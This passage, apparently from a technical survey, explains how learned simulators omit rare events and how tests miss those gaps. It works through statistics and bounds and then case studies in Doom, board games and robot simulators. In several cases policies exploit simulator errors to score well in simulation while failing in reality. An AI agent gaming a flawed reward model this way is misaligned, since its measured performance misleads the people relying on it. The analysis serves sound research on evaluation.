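One mismatch proves the program wrong in these games, but one real slip on the ramp is much weaker evidence, because a correct simulator also gives "no slip" a probability of 99.9% at every step. The engineer has to compare slip rates, which takes more data. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the simulator produces slips half as often, which is enough to make the ramp look like the better route. In 20,000 simulated steps, a correct simulator produces 20 slips on average and the faulty one 10. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer slips is 4% with the correct simulator and 79% with the faulty one. Detecting a halved rate fairly reliably therefore takes about seven times as many steps as detecting a complete absence of slips.

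### Comparing real and simulated counts

Usually the engineer doesn't know the true rate either and has to estimate it from real rollouts. Suppose 5,000 real rollouts contain five falls and 5,000 simulated rollouts contain none. If the two rates were equal, each fall would be equally likely to turn up in either set, so the chance that all five are real would be (1/2)^5, or about 3%. In general, the chance that all k events fall on the real side is

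(n_real / (n_real + n_sim))^k.

With 50,000 simulated rollouts, this chance is (1/11)^5, or about 6 in a million. The table gives the chance for other combinations, all with 5,000 real rollouts and no simulated events.

| Real events | 5,000 simulated rollouts | 50,000 simulated rollouts | 500,000 simulated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.08% | 0.0001% |
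| 5 | 3% | 0.0006% | under 0.0001% |

Simulated rollouts are easy to produce, so the number of real events limits the test. If the simulator never produces falls, a single real fall and enough simulated rollouts can reveal the omission, but simulated rollouts alone cannot. If falls occur in 1 in 1,000 rollouts, an engineer needs 5,000 real rollouts to record five falls on average, and about 9,200 to be 95% sure of recording at least five. A later section describes ways to make a simulator's rare events appear sooner, but these reduce only the number of simulated rollouts needed.

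More simulation also can't remove the uncertainty about the real rate. Five falls in 5,000 real rollouts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 430. Suppose we ran enough simulated rollouts to know that the simulator's rate is 1 in 2,000. If the real rate were the same, 5,000 real rollouts would still contain five or more falls 11% of the time. The data therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the simulator produces half as many falls as it should.

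These calculations assume that the rollouts are independent, that both sets use the same starting situations and policy, and that the engineer chose the event before looking at the results. If an engineer instead checks 50 kinds of accident in real and simulated sets of equal size, and each kind occurs five times across the two sets, one or two kinds will on average have all five occurrences in the real set, even if the simulator is perfect.

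### The probability of events that no one has recorded

All these tests need a named event to count. An engineer may also want to know how likely reality is to produce something that isn't in the recording at all. The standard estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to their work on breaking the Enigma cipher. The engineer sorts n independent rollouts into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once, f₁. The estimated probability that the next rollout will be of a new kind, known as the missing mass, is

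f₁ / n.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. One can leave out each rollout in turn and check whether the others include its kind. If they don't, that rollout would have been a surprise. This happens only for kinds that appear once, so the fraction of surprises is f₁/n. If 5,000 real rollouts include ten kinds seen once, the estimate is 0.2%.

When applied to simulated rollouts, the estimate measures how much of what the simulator can produce is still unseen. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to samples from language models and treats a fall towards zero as a sign that further sampling will find little that is new. A simulator that never produces a slip would pass this check almost at once, because all its ramp crossings are of the same kind. To find out how much of reality is missing from the recording, the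 engineer has to count real rollouts.

The guarantees for the estimate are too loose for rare events. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, which for 5,000 rollouts means a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an older guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

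1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n).

At 95% confidence and 5,000 rollouts, this comes to about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 26 million rollouts. The error is usually much smaller when few kinds appear only once, but this isn't guaranteed. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution, where consistent means that the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1.

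Counting the steps of one long rollout as if they were independent can make the estimate badly wrong. Pananjady and colleagues analyse a process that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to a random one. Suppose it has 100,000 equally likely states and jumps with probability 1% at each step. In 5,000 steps it visits about 50 states, so more than 99.9% of the probability is still unseen. But it stays in most of those states for many steps, so hardly any appear exactly once, and f₁/n is about 0.01%. They fix this by ignoring the steps just before and after the one being tested when they check whether its state appears elsewhere. The excluded window must be long enough that steps outside it are nearly independent of the step being tested.

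A harder problem is deciding what counts as a kind. The estimate is zero if "the robot moved" is the only kind, and 100% if every small difference in joint angles makes a new kind, because every rollout is then unique. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with recordings from wearable motion sensors. They sorted the same 1,533 five-second windows by activity, then added the tilt of the sensor, then the intensity of the movement. The number of kinds rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the share of the data in kinds with too few examples rose too. They point out that merging kinds can only lower the true share, so a coarse sorting gives a lower bound. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* describes the opposite error, in which counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates f₁ and makes the estimate an upper bound.

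Even a correct estimate of the missing mass gives only a total. A missing mass of 0.2% could be one event with a rate of 1 in 500 or a thousand far rarer events, and the estimate doesn't show whether any of them is dangerous. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind of event by its risk, but an engineer can't assign a risk to an event that nobody has thought of.

### What a small error per step guarantees

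Another approach is to bound the harm without naming the event. Suppose that at every step p and q differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any set of next states, a measure called total variation distance. A real rollout and a simulated one then part company with probability at most ε per step, and so with probability at most εH over H steps. If parting changes the total reward by at most C, the value of any policy π in reality, J_p(π), and in the simulator, J_q(π), satisfy

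|J_p(π) − J_q(π)| ≤ ε · H · C.

For the slip-free simulator of the ramp, ε is 0.001, H is 100 and C is 200, so the bound is 20. The actual error is 19.

The small difference arises because the formula counts further slips after the robot has already slipped. Such bounds are called the simulation lemma, and Lobel and Parr (2024) removed the double counting in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions and prove that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it. On the ramp, the bound becomes 200 × (1 − 0.999^100), which matches the actual value of 19.

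The correction matters more when the error is large or the horizon is long. If a policy can earn up to 1 unit of reward at every step, a longer horizon also puts more reward at stake, so the classic bound grows with the square of the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. A discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward count for 1% less with each step of delay and limits the total to 100. With ε at 0.05, the classic bound on the value error is then 495, almost five times the largest possible total. Lobel and Parr's bound is 83, and they prove that no better bound is possible from the same information.

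A bound on value error is useful for choosing a policy only if it is smaller than the difference in value between the options. The ramp's true value is about 9 units lower than the detour's. If the simulator models the detour correctly, an error of less than 9 on the ramp cannot reverse the choice, so ε must be below 9 / (100 × 200), or about 0.00045. An accuracy of 99.9% per step is therefore not enough. This ramp requires 99.955%, and a longer ramp or a larger penalty for slipping would require even higher accuracy.

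A large error can also be harmless. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly, but every policy has the same value in it as in the real room.

### When the policy leaves the test data

The bound so far requires the error to be small at every step, but a weaker condition is enough for one policy. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. Engineers usually average the error over held-out recordings that another policy collected instead.

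If a tenth of the recorded steps are on the ramp and the simulator is perfect elsewhere, its average error over the recording is 0.0001. The formula then gives 0.0001 × 100 × 200 = 2, although the actual error is 19. The result is too low because the policy trained in the simulator spends all its time on the ramp, where the error is ten times the average over the recording.

Dann and colleagues correct for this with a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any policy of interest visits a state-action pair more often than it appears in the data. Multiplying the average error by κ makes the bound valid again. Here κ is 10, which brings it back to 20. If only one recorded step in 10,000 were on the ramp, κ would be 10,000. If the recording contained no ramp steps, the measured error would be zero, κ would be infinite and there would be no guarantee. An engineer can't calculate κ without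 knowing which states the policies will visit, and training moves the policies towards states where the simulator is wrong.

In games, κ can grow exponentially with the number of moves. If a player has b options at each of m moves, a player who aims for a certain position can reach it up to b^m times as often as one who moves at random. Aguilar Martín works this out for Leduc poker, a simplified game with up to three options at each of eight moves. If a simulator passes 8,000 random games, the chance of meeting an error in random play is at most about 0.04%, at 95% confidence. For an arbitrary player, that bound must be multiplied by 3^8 = 6,561, which gives about 2.5 and is useless because no probability can exceed 1. If half of the 8,000 test games come from a trusted, competent player instead, the chance that this player meets an error is at most 0.075%, but this bound covers only players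 who behave like the one in the test.

A planner that searches ahead also queries the simulator about moves it never makes. Aguilar Martín proves that a faulty game model changes the expected score (from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win) by at most the probability that the search ever queries the model where it is wrong. Test data for a planner therefore need to include the positions it considers as well as those it reaches.

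### Scores and the tail of a distribution

For quantities such as rainfall, researchers usually test a simulator by scoring its predicted distribution against what happened. A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. The negative log-likelihood used in training is an example. A simulator can have a nearly perfect proper score even if the tail of its distribution is far from correct.

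Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove it by mixing two distributions. Let G be the true distribution, F one with a heavier tail, and λ a small weight. Consider the forecast (1 − λ)G + λF, and let S(A, B) be the expected penalty for forecasting A when outcomes follow B. Compared with the perfect forecast G, the extra penalty is at most

λ/(1 − λ) · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)],

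which shrinks to zero with λ. The tail doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose real daily rainfall never exceeds 300 mm, and F allows up to 1,000 mm. The mixture allows 1,000 mm even if λ is one in a billion. For any proper score with finite expected values, there are therefore forecasts with the wrong kind of tail whose expected scores are as close to perfect as one likes. This includes scores that give extra weight to extremes, which weather researchers use and a later section describes.

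Here the faulty forecast has too much tail, but the same algebra covers a simulator that leaves the tail out. If reality is the mixture and the simulator predicts only G, its extra expected penalty is at most λ · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]. If λ is 0.001, the omission adds at most a thousandth of the extra expected penalty for predicting G when outcomes come from F. The only exception is the infinite log-likelihood penalty for a real outcome that the simulator gives zero probability.

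The theorem concerns properties such as the largest possible value or the rate at which the tail eventually decays. Brehmer and Strokorb note that scores can still assess less extreme quantities, such as a high quantile, for example the level that rainfall exceeds on one day in 1,000. A score can also assess that quantile together with the average rainfall on days that exceed it. Scores can also test the probability of a slip, or of more than 200 mm of rain, because a suitable proper score is lowest only at the true probability. Engineers can therefore test the tail up to a level they choose, but they can't use the score to conclude anything about what lies beyond it.

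*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score, and the ramp example shows how large. The Brier score, a common proper score for yes-or-no events, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a slip and 0 for no slip. A simulator that predicts a slip probability of zero has an expected score only one millionth worse than a correct one. In a test on 3,000 real ramp steps, the slip-free simulator gets the better score whenever the robot slips fewer than twice, which happens about 20% of the time.

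## Controlled experiments in games and simple physics

An experimenter who knows exactly which event a simulator lacks can measure how much the omission hurts an agent's performance. This is possible in games and simple physics because the true rules are available and real test runs are easy to carry out.

### *Doom* without fireballs

The first well-known case is Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment with *Take Cover*, a scenario in the shooting game *Doom*. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stand still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 games.

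Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. Such a player survives about 210 steps on average, so nearly all of the games must have ended in death, and the recording contained many fireballs. One network compressed each frame to 64 numbers. A second network, which keeps a running memory of earlier frames, predicted the next 64 numbers and the chance that the player dies. According to the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), it described each number with a mixture of five bell curves. This let it represent both a monster that fires and one that doesn't. The agent had only 1,088 adjustable weights, and an evolutionary algorithm selected the weights with which it survived longest in the simulator.

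In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts, and it could make a fireball vanish as it began to form. This is model exploitation. The simulator could produce fireballs, but it had also learned a false connection between the player's movements and the monsters' shots. Ha and Schmidhuber think the agent found this trick more easily because it could read the simulator's entire memory, which players of the real game can't do.

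The other way was the low sampling temperature mentioned earlier. At a temperature of 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, and Ha and Schmidhuber call this mode collapse. The temperature formula reduces a 10% probability to about 1 in 3.5 billion at that setting. Rollouts from a trained agent might look the same in both cases, but a player that moves at random would tell them apart, because fireballs would appear only in the first simulator.

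Ha and Schmidhuber then trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the simulator | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random player | – | 210 |

The agent trained at a temperature of 0.10 had a nearly perfect score in the simulator but did no better than a random player in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber describe it as worse than random, but scores varied so much between games that the gap of 17 steps could be chance. An engineer who chose the temperature with the best simulated score would have picked the agent that did worst in the real game.

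The table also shows that too much randomness hurts. Temperature affects every random choice the simulator makes, so raising it brings back the fireballs but also makes them move less predictably, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. If death depends mostly on luck, good and bad dodging earn similar scores, and the evolutionary algorithm has little to select on. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.30 also played more cautiously, and its real scores had a standard deviation of 139 steps, against 556 at 1.15.

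A later experiment on a car-racing game showed the same pattern. In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) trained agents entirely inside a learned simulator and added random noise to its states. A little noise raised the average score on the real track from 399 to 455, but much stronger noise lowered it to 147.

The benefit of adjusting the temperature in *Take Cover* is less certain. Wellmer and Kwok rebuilt the simulator and report that they could not reproduce the temperature results. Their agent, trained without temperature adjustment, averaged 849 steps over 1,000 real games, close to the original 868 at a temperature of 1. The peak of 1,092 at 1.15 may therefore be partly due to a lucky training run. The disappearance of the fireballs at 0.1 is easier to believe because it follows from how temperature affects sampling.

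Temperature also changes everything else in the simulator, so the experiment can't isolate how much the missing fireballs affect each score. It does show that a simulator can fail to produce an event even when the recording contains it thousands of times.

A deliberate design choice also made the simulator lose rare events. It declared the player dead only if the predicted probability of death exceeded 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing deaths at random, because death is unlikely at any single step. But a player who faces a 30% risk of death on four steps in a row always survives under this rule, although the true chance of survival is 24%. The rule probably matters little in *Take Cover*, where a fireball that reaches the player makes death almost certain.

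### A game program that lacks one rule

Aguilar Martín removed a single rule from a simulator and left everything else unchanged, which gives much clearer evidence about cause. The simulators are the game programs from the previous section. The language model writes each program from the game's written rules and the same random games used to test it, and a planner then chooses moves by searching ahead in the program.

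The game resembles chess but is played on a 5 × 5 board, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Under the original rules, the game is a draw if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break that instead gives the win to the player with more pieces left. The tie-break decides about 2.5% of games between random players, whose blunders usually end the game sooner.

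Skilled players meet the tie-break rule many times more often than random players do. Aguilar Martín says it decides about half of competent games, but this looks too high because the rule can apply only in games that reach the move limit. Two separate measurements put that share at 43% and 28%, depending on the setup.

To measure how the tie-break affects the planner's score, Aguilar Martín handwrote two versions of the game, identical except that one lacked the tie-break, and gave both to the same planner. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner scored 0.495 against an identical opponent with the full rules and 0.404 without the tie-break. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the difference of 0.091 has a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117. Because nothing else differed, the missing rule must have caused the lower score. A planner that expects a draw at the limit has no reason to stay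 ahead in pieces as it approaches.

The faulty version scored at least 98% on the usual measure, accuracy over the positions the planner visited, because few of those positions were at the move limit with unequal pieces.

Aguilar Martín then repeated the test with programs that a language model had written from rules that left out the tie-break. Of 20 such programs, nine passed by predicting every transition in their sample of about 40 games. None of those nine samples contained a game decided by the tie-break. Ten other samples did, and all ten of those programs failed. The last program failed because it got the basic game wrong. The nine that passed scored 0.345 on average, which is 0.154 below the fair baseline. The shortfall was 0.091 in the hand-written test, and it was probably larger here because the programs had other small faults. When the written rules included the tie-break, all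 20 programs passed and the shortfall was 0.024.

### The harm law

These results fit a simple formula. Let r be the share of random games in which the rule matters, N the number of games in the test, and κ the play cost, meaning how much the planner's average score drops if the rule is missing. The expected harm is

harm = κ · (1 − r)^N.

The second factor is the probability, derived in the previous section, that the whole test misses the rule. To see how the two factors interact, Aguilar Martín varied the limit at which the tie-break applies. A later limit makes the tie-break rarer in random play. The table uses κ = 0.12 throughout, a round figure within the range of several measurements.

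| Move limit | Random games the rule decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Harm with 20 test games | Harm with 40 | Harm with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

Harm is near zero when the rule is common enough for the test to detect, and it approaches the full loss in play as the rule becomes rarer. Doubling the number of test games reduces harm a lot in the middle rows of the table but much less in the bottom rows.

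The miss probability is exact for independent games, but treating κ as constant is an assumption. A rarer event usually does less total damage because the agent also meets it less often. In this game, however, as the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, skilled players reached it in 18% to 28% of games with no clear trend, while the share for random players fell from 44% to 7%. If an event becomes equally rare for the trained agent and for the tests, κ shrinks along with r and the expected harm eventually falls again.

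We can also check the formula against the 20 programs written without the tie-break. With κ at 0.091 and a 36% chance of a miss, it predicts an average harm of about 0.03 per program. The measured average is 9/20 × 0.154, or about 0.07, if we count rejected programs as harmless. It is higher than predicted because the accepted programs had other faults and because ten of the 20 samples happened to lack the tie-break, when about seven would be expected.

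### When random tests were good enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for this kind of failure in games whose written rules were complete, and didn't find it. Two language models wrote 30 programs for three games: a larger version of tic-tac-toe, the chess-like game without the added tie-break, and *Trike*, a recent board game. Twenty-three programs passed the test, and all of them were correct or very nearly correct about the positions a planner visits. The other seven failed outright. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked one accepted program on all 5,478 positions that can occur and found no error that could affect a planner.

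Attempts to build a harmful gap into *Connect Four* also failed. Every added rule that strongly affected skilled play decided at least 12% of random games too, so a set of 40 random games would have less than a 1% chance of including none decided by that rule. Random players in *Connect Four* reach by chance the situations that a planner can force. The chess-like game is different because skilled players survive much longer than random ones, so they reach situations that random games seldom contain.

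Outside board games, a random or clumsy test policy may also be enough if it fails in all the ways a skilled one can. But it is likely to miss failures that happen only after a long stretch of competent behaviour, such as a robot slipping at the top of a ramp that a clumsy robot never climbs.

### Why examples did not restore the rule

Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing the language model games decided by the tie-break, but none of them fixed the program. In one trial the model received 54 transitions from real games that demonstrated the rule. The resulting program predicted 95.9% of transitions correctly but still had no tie-break. Adding artificial positions that could never arise in play gave worse results, and the larger model's accuracy fell to 0.4%. Once the written rules included the tie-break, the model coded it correctly at the first attempt.

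In a larger trial, two models wrote 120 programs from samples of 40 to 200 games, with fresh games at every round of correction. None contained the tie-break rule. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages sent to the model had left out the correct outcomes. After this was fixed, 12 new programs also lacked the rule. Nine of them predicted 99.9% of transitions correctly and were wrong only where the tie-break applied.

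Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate written rules into code but do not infer missing ones. But the examples also contradicted the incomplete rules, which treated a game at the move limit as a draw. In a small additional test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet considered the mismatched positions and judged its draw correct because it followed the specification. A programmer might reasonably do the same. The main trials used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it, and Aguilar Martín accepts that stronger models may do better.

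This result also doesn't carry over directly to neural simulators. They learn from recorded transitions, usually without written rules, so more examples of a rare event may well help them. A later section covers experiments that tried adding such examples.

The programs failed the test as soon as the test games included the tie-break, so the test detected the fault even though attempts to correct it failed.

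### *Beacon*, where one competent game is enough

Aguilar Martín also designed a game, *Beacon*, to make the gap between random and competent play as wide as possible. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. They take turns for eight rounds, and on each turn the player's own type determines which one of two moves is safe. A player who knows the rules always survives, while a random player has a 50% chance of losing on every turn. After the eighth round, both players guess the other's type. If only one player guesses correctly, that player wins. Otherwise, the game is a draw. Guessing should be easy, since a single safe move reveals the type of the player who made it.

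The faulty simulator is correct about everything except the final round, when it reports the opponent's type the wrong way round. Two random players both survive to that round with probability

(1/2)^16 ≈ 1 in 65,000,

so 2,000 random games have a 97% chance of never reaching it. In the actual test the simulator made no mistake in 8,156 checks. It then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct rules. Two players with correct rules always draw, so the play cost is exactly 0.5 and the harm law gives an expected harm of 0.485. With only four rounds, random players would reach the end about once in 256 games, and the same test would almost certainly catch the error.

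To repair the test, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players. That game exposed the fault, with four mismatches in 8,190 checks. The competent players used the true rules, which matters because a planner relying on the faulty simulator might have avoided the positions where the simulator was wrong. A search that always explored the deepest position first also found the error, after only 17 positions.

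*Beacon* proves that a test can almost completely miss an error that decides every game. Aguilar Martín built it for that purpose, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are. The error is also unusually easy to repair here, because every competent game reaches the faulty round. In the ramp experiment, even a robot that always takes the ramp slips in fewer than one crossing in ten, so one competent run would usually not reveal the error.

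### Rare physics shown on video

In the board games the rule was either missing or present, but recordings used to train a neural network more often contain a few examples of a rare behaviour among many common ones. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained on such data follow what they have just been shown or default to the common behaviour. Its benchmark, TailWorld, simulates collisions between a disc and a movable pillar or, in three dimensions, between a sphere and a movable cylinder.

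The objects' bounciness and relative masses are hidden properties that vary from scene to scene, and neither affects how the objects look or how they move before they touch. A model first receives a demonstration in which the objects collide, then half a second of a new scene that obeys the same physical rule. No collision has happened yet in the new scene, and the model must predict the next five seconds. The opening of the new scene is the same under every rule, so the model can infer the rule only from the demonstration.

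For each synthetic scene, Xiao and colleagues started from the same point and computed the correct future under each of two rules, the demonstrated one and one that was common in training. If the model's prediction is closer to the second future, the model has replaced the rare behaviour with the common one.

Rare rules always make up 5% of the training examples, while common rules make up 5%, 20% or 80%, and other rules fill the remainder. The expected number of rare examples therefore stays the same, so if predictions of rare collisions get worse as the common rule's share grows, a shortage of rare examples can't be the reason. Ordinary datasets mix the effect of such a shortage with the effect of the common rule's larger share.

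A preference for common rules isn't always a mistake. Suppose a demonstration fits the rare rule ten times better than the common one. If the common rule is 16 times as frequent, the probability of the rare rule is still only

10 / (10 + 16) ≈ 38%,

so the common rule is the better single guess. If both rules are equally frequent, the same demonstration makes the rare rule 91% likely. A simulator that draws from these probabilities would show the rare collision 38% of the time in the first case. One that always returns its single best guess would never show it. The preference becomes a plain error when the demonstration leaves no real doubt, or when the simulator will run in places where the rare rule is no longer rare.

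Xiao and colleagues also built a predictor, RIFT, that makes this trade-off adjustable. It gives each candidate rule a cost E for how poorly it explains the demonstration, and subtracts a bonus of τ log n, where n is how often the rule appeared in training. A rare rule beats a common one only if

E_common − E_rare > τ log(n_common / n_rare).

Setting τ to zero removes the advantage of common rules without retraining the network.

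The next table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions for RIFT, for the best of five other trained predictors in each setting, and for two large video generators.

| Model | Disc and pillar | Sphere and cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| Best other trained predictor | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 (2 billion parameters) | 0.438 | 0.587 |
| Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 0.469 | 0.686 |

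These figures measure overall accuracy, not how often a model falls back on the common rule. Example trajectories give more direct evidence of that. After a collision, MaNGO, the best of the other predictors on the disc and pillar, stayed closer to the path predicted by the common rule than to the true path. In another test, Xiao and colleagues changed only the demonstration for a disc-and-pillar scene, keeping the starting point fixed. RIFT's predictions moved in the right direction in every valid case, so the demonstrations contained enough information for a model to use.

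The experiments reveal least about the two video generators, the only large simulators tested. Xiao and colleagues did not train or fine-tune them, so they could not control how often each kind of collision appeared in their training data. The generators' large errors could come from a bias toward common physics, from unfamiliar scenes, or from a general weakness at predicting motion. No one trained an agent inside any of the models tested, so TailWorld shows how predictions can go wrong but not how those errors would affect a policy.

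### Many events at the wrong rates

A more complicated game is closer to the simulators engineers use in practice, but makes it harder to prove cause and effect. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, built a learned simulator of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. A policy trained only inside the simulator won 70% of its real games on one side of the map. It won none on the other side, where the game's standard policy also never wins when it plays against itself.

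Kieto started the real game and the simulator from the same states, gave both the same recorded actions, and counted events over short stretches of play. Simulated heroes died 42% as often as real ones, and stuns, which briefly stop a hero from acting, occurred 17% as often. Towers fell at 106% of the real rate. Healing occurred at 91% of the real rate, but only 3% of simulated heals matched a real one by the same hero at about the same time. The simulator produced nearly the right number of heals without linking them to the situations that call for healing.

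The policy's habits in the real game resembled these errors. It was good at destroying towers, but only 7% of its kills followed a stun, compared with 26% for the standard policy, and each of its heals reached an average of 0.13 teammates, compared with 0.83. Its heroes also died 3.3 times for every kill. Kieto attributes this to the deaths missing from the simulator, because heroes who survive too many simulated fights learn to take too many risks.

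The figures for stuns and heals fit this account better than those for deaths. The policy's games lasted more than twice as long as the standard policy's. Its heroes died about 5 times per 1,000 time steps, compared with about 14 for the standard policy, but they got few kills in return. Kieto also points out that the simulator produced twice as many uses of hero abilities as the real game, yet the policy used them at a normal rate.

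At one stage, further training taught the policy to avoid fights, the opposite of what missing deaths would suggest. Its real wins fell almost to zero, and its real kills and deaths fell too. The simulator gave too much reward for safe play, and the training reward also included a penalty for dying. None of the quantities Kieto measured inside the simulator followed the decline closely. Simulated reward had a correlation of 0.23 with real wins, compared with 0.84 for real kills. When several events have the wrong rates, knowing that one is too rare isn't enough to predict what a policy will learn.

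Kieto calls the link between the simulator's gaps and the policy's habits an inference, and proposes testing it by correcting the stuns and deaths in the simulator, or removing stuns from the real game, and seeing whether the policy's behaviour changes accordingly. This would be the equivalent of Aguilar Martín's two hand-written programs. The test is feasible because the simulator works with an explicit list of every unit's position, health and remaining stun time. With a simulator that generates only video, an engineer would first need a reliable way to recognise a stun in the picture, and would have no single rule to switch on or off.

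The choice of policy also affects whether a test reveals a simulator's faults. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines five agents that play *Pong* well after training using learned simulators. When each agent's own policy played in its simulator, the pictures stayed consistent. A separate policy, trained in the real game, exposed errors in how the simulators moved and drew the objects. Each agent had learned together with its simulator, so testing with only the agent's own play would have missed those errors.

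## Robot simulators that seldom show failure

Nobody has a complete list of the events that a robot simulator used in practice leaves out. Auditors therefore run the same policies in the simulator and in a reference environment, and compare how often and in what ways the policies fail.

### A recording without a fall

Singh audited the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator describes the robot by 45 numbers, such as body speed, tilt and joint angles, and uses no camera images. It predicts the next 45 numbers from the last 32 steps and the commands sent to the robot's 12 joints. The developers released their code, one trained model and one recording, and Singh used the recording to train new simulators of the same design.

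The recording has 10,000 rows, covering ten 20-second episodes of walking. The robot trots on flat ground and never falls, which is unsurprising with a good walking policy. The developers' own policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes when Singh ran it in a physics model of the robot. At that rate, ten episodes would contain no fall 88% of the time, and a 95% chance of recording a fall would require about 240 episodes, or 80 minutes of walking.

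A second network in the simulator predicts foot contacts and whether the robot has fallen, which ends the episode. The recording contains no falls for it to learn from. It also trains only on recorded states, whereas the network that predicts the robot's motion trains on its own predictions, eight steps at a time. In a rollout, the second network receives states generated by the motion network, and nothing checks its output. If the simulated body tips over and the second network doesn't predict a fall, the episode continues.

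### Policies that fell in every test

Singh trained walking policies entirely inside the simulators and tested each for 80 episodes in the physics model. The policies from three rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes, though they had each fallen in at most one of 512 episodes (0.2%) inside the simulators. A policy trained in the developers' released model fell in 10% of its physics episodes.

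The three policies that always fell earned more simulated reward (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in their own simulators) than the better policy (2.07 in the released model). The rewards are not strictly comparable, because the released model applies a penalty for uncertainty that the rebuilt simulators lacked.

Errors that build up over a long rollout could have caused the missing falls. To check this, Singh gave the simulators the robot's true recent motion instead of their own predictions. The simulators still predicted a real fall within 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases, so accumulated error can't be the whole explanation. The released model missed all eight falls of its own policy. That estimate is rough, because a model that caught 30% of falls would still miss eight in a row about 6% of the time.

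Singh calls this model exploitation, and the simulators had other weaknesses that training could exploit. The failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released model. Only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates that the policies practised were close to any in the recording. No experiment added falls to the recording while keeping everything else the same, so the audit can't show how much of the harm came from the missing falls and how much came from poor predictions in unfamiliar states.

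The missing falls may not have been the only problem. Singh also used the same recording to train a simulator with five sets of predictions. It predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17, although the recording contained no falls. Of two policies trained in this design, one stood still in the physics model and the other fell in every episode. A network trained without examples of an event may assign it almost any probability in unfamiliar states.

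### Uncertainty with the right order and the wrong size

The released model predicts each next state five times, using five output layers on one shared network. Training subtracts the spread of those predictions from the policy's reward. This penalty for uncertainty should discourage exploitation of the model by steering the policy away from states where the predictions disagree.

The spread ranked errors well. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same order. This is partly because both quantities grow during any rollout. With the rollout and step number held fixed, the correlation was 0.42.

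The predicted spread was far too small. If it were calibrated, 68% of true outcomes would lie within one predicted standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. To cover 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger one step ahead and 31 times larger at 100 steps. Engineers can compensate for a constant factor by giving the penalty more weight, but a single weight can't correct a factor that grows during the rollout. The released model may have been trained on this recording, in which case its calibration on new data could be even worse.

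Singh attributed the small spread partly to the model's design. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much they can disagree. The released code also averages their predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all five. When each predictor continued from its own predictions instead, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Separately trained models can also make the same error, as a later section explains.

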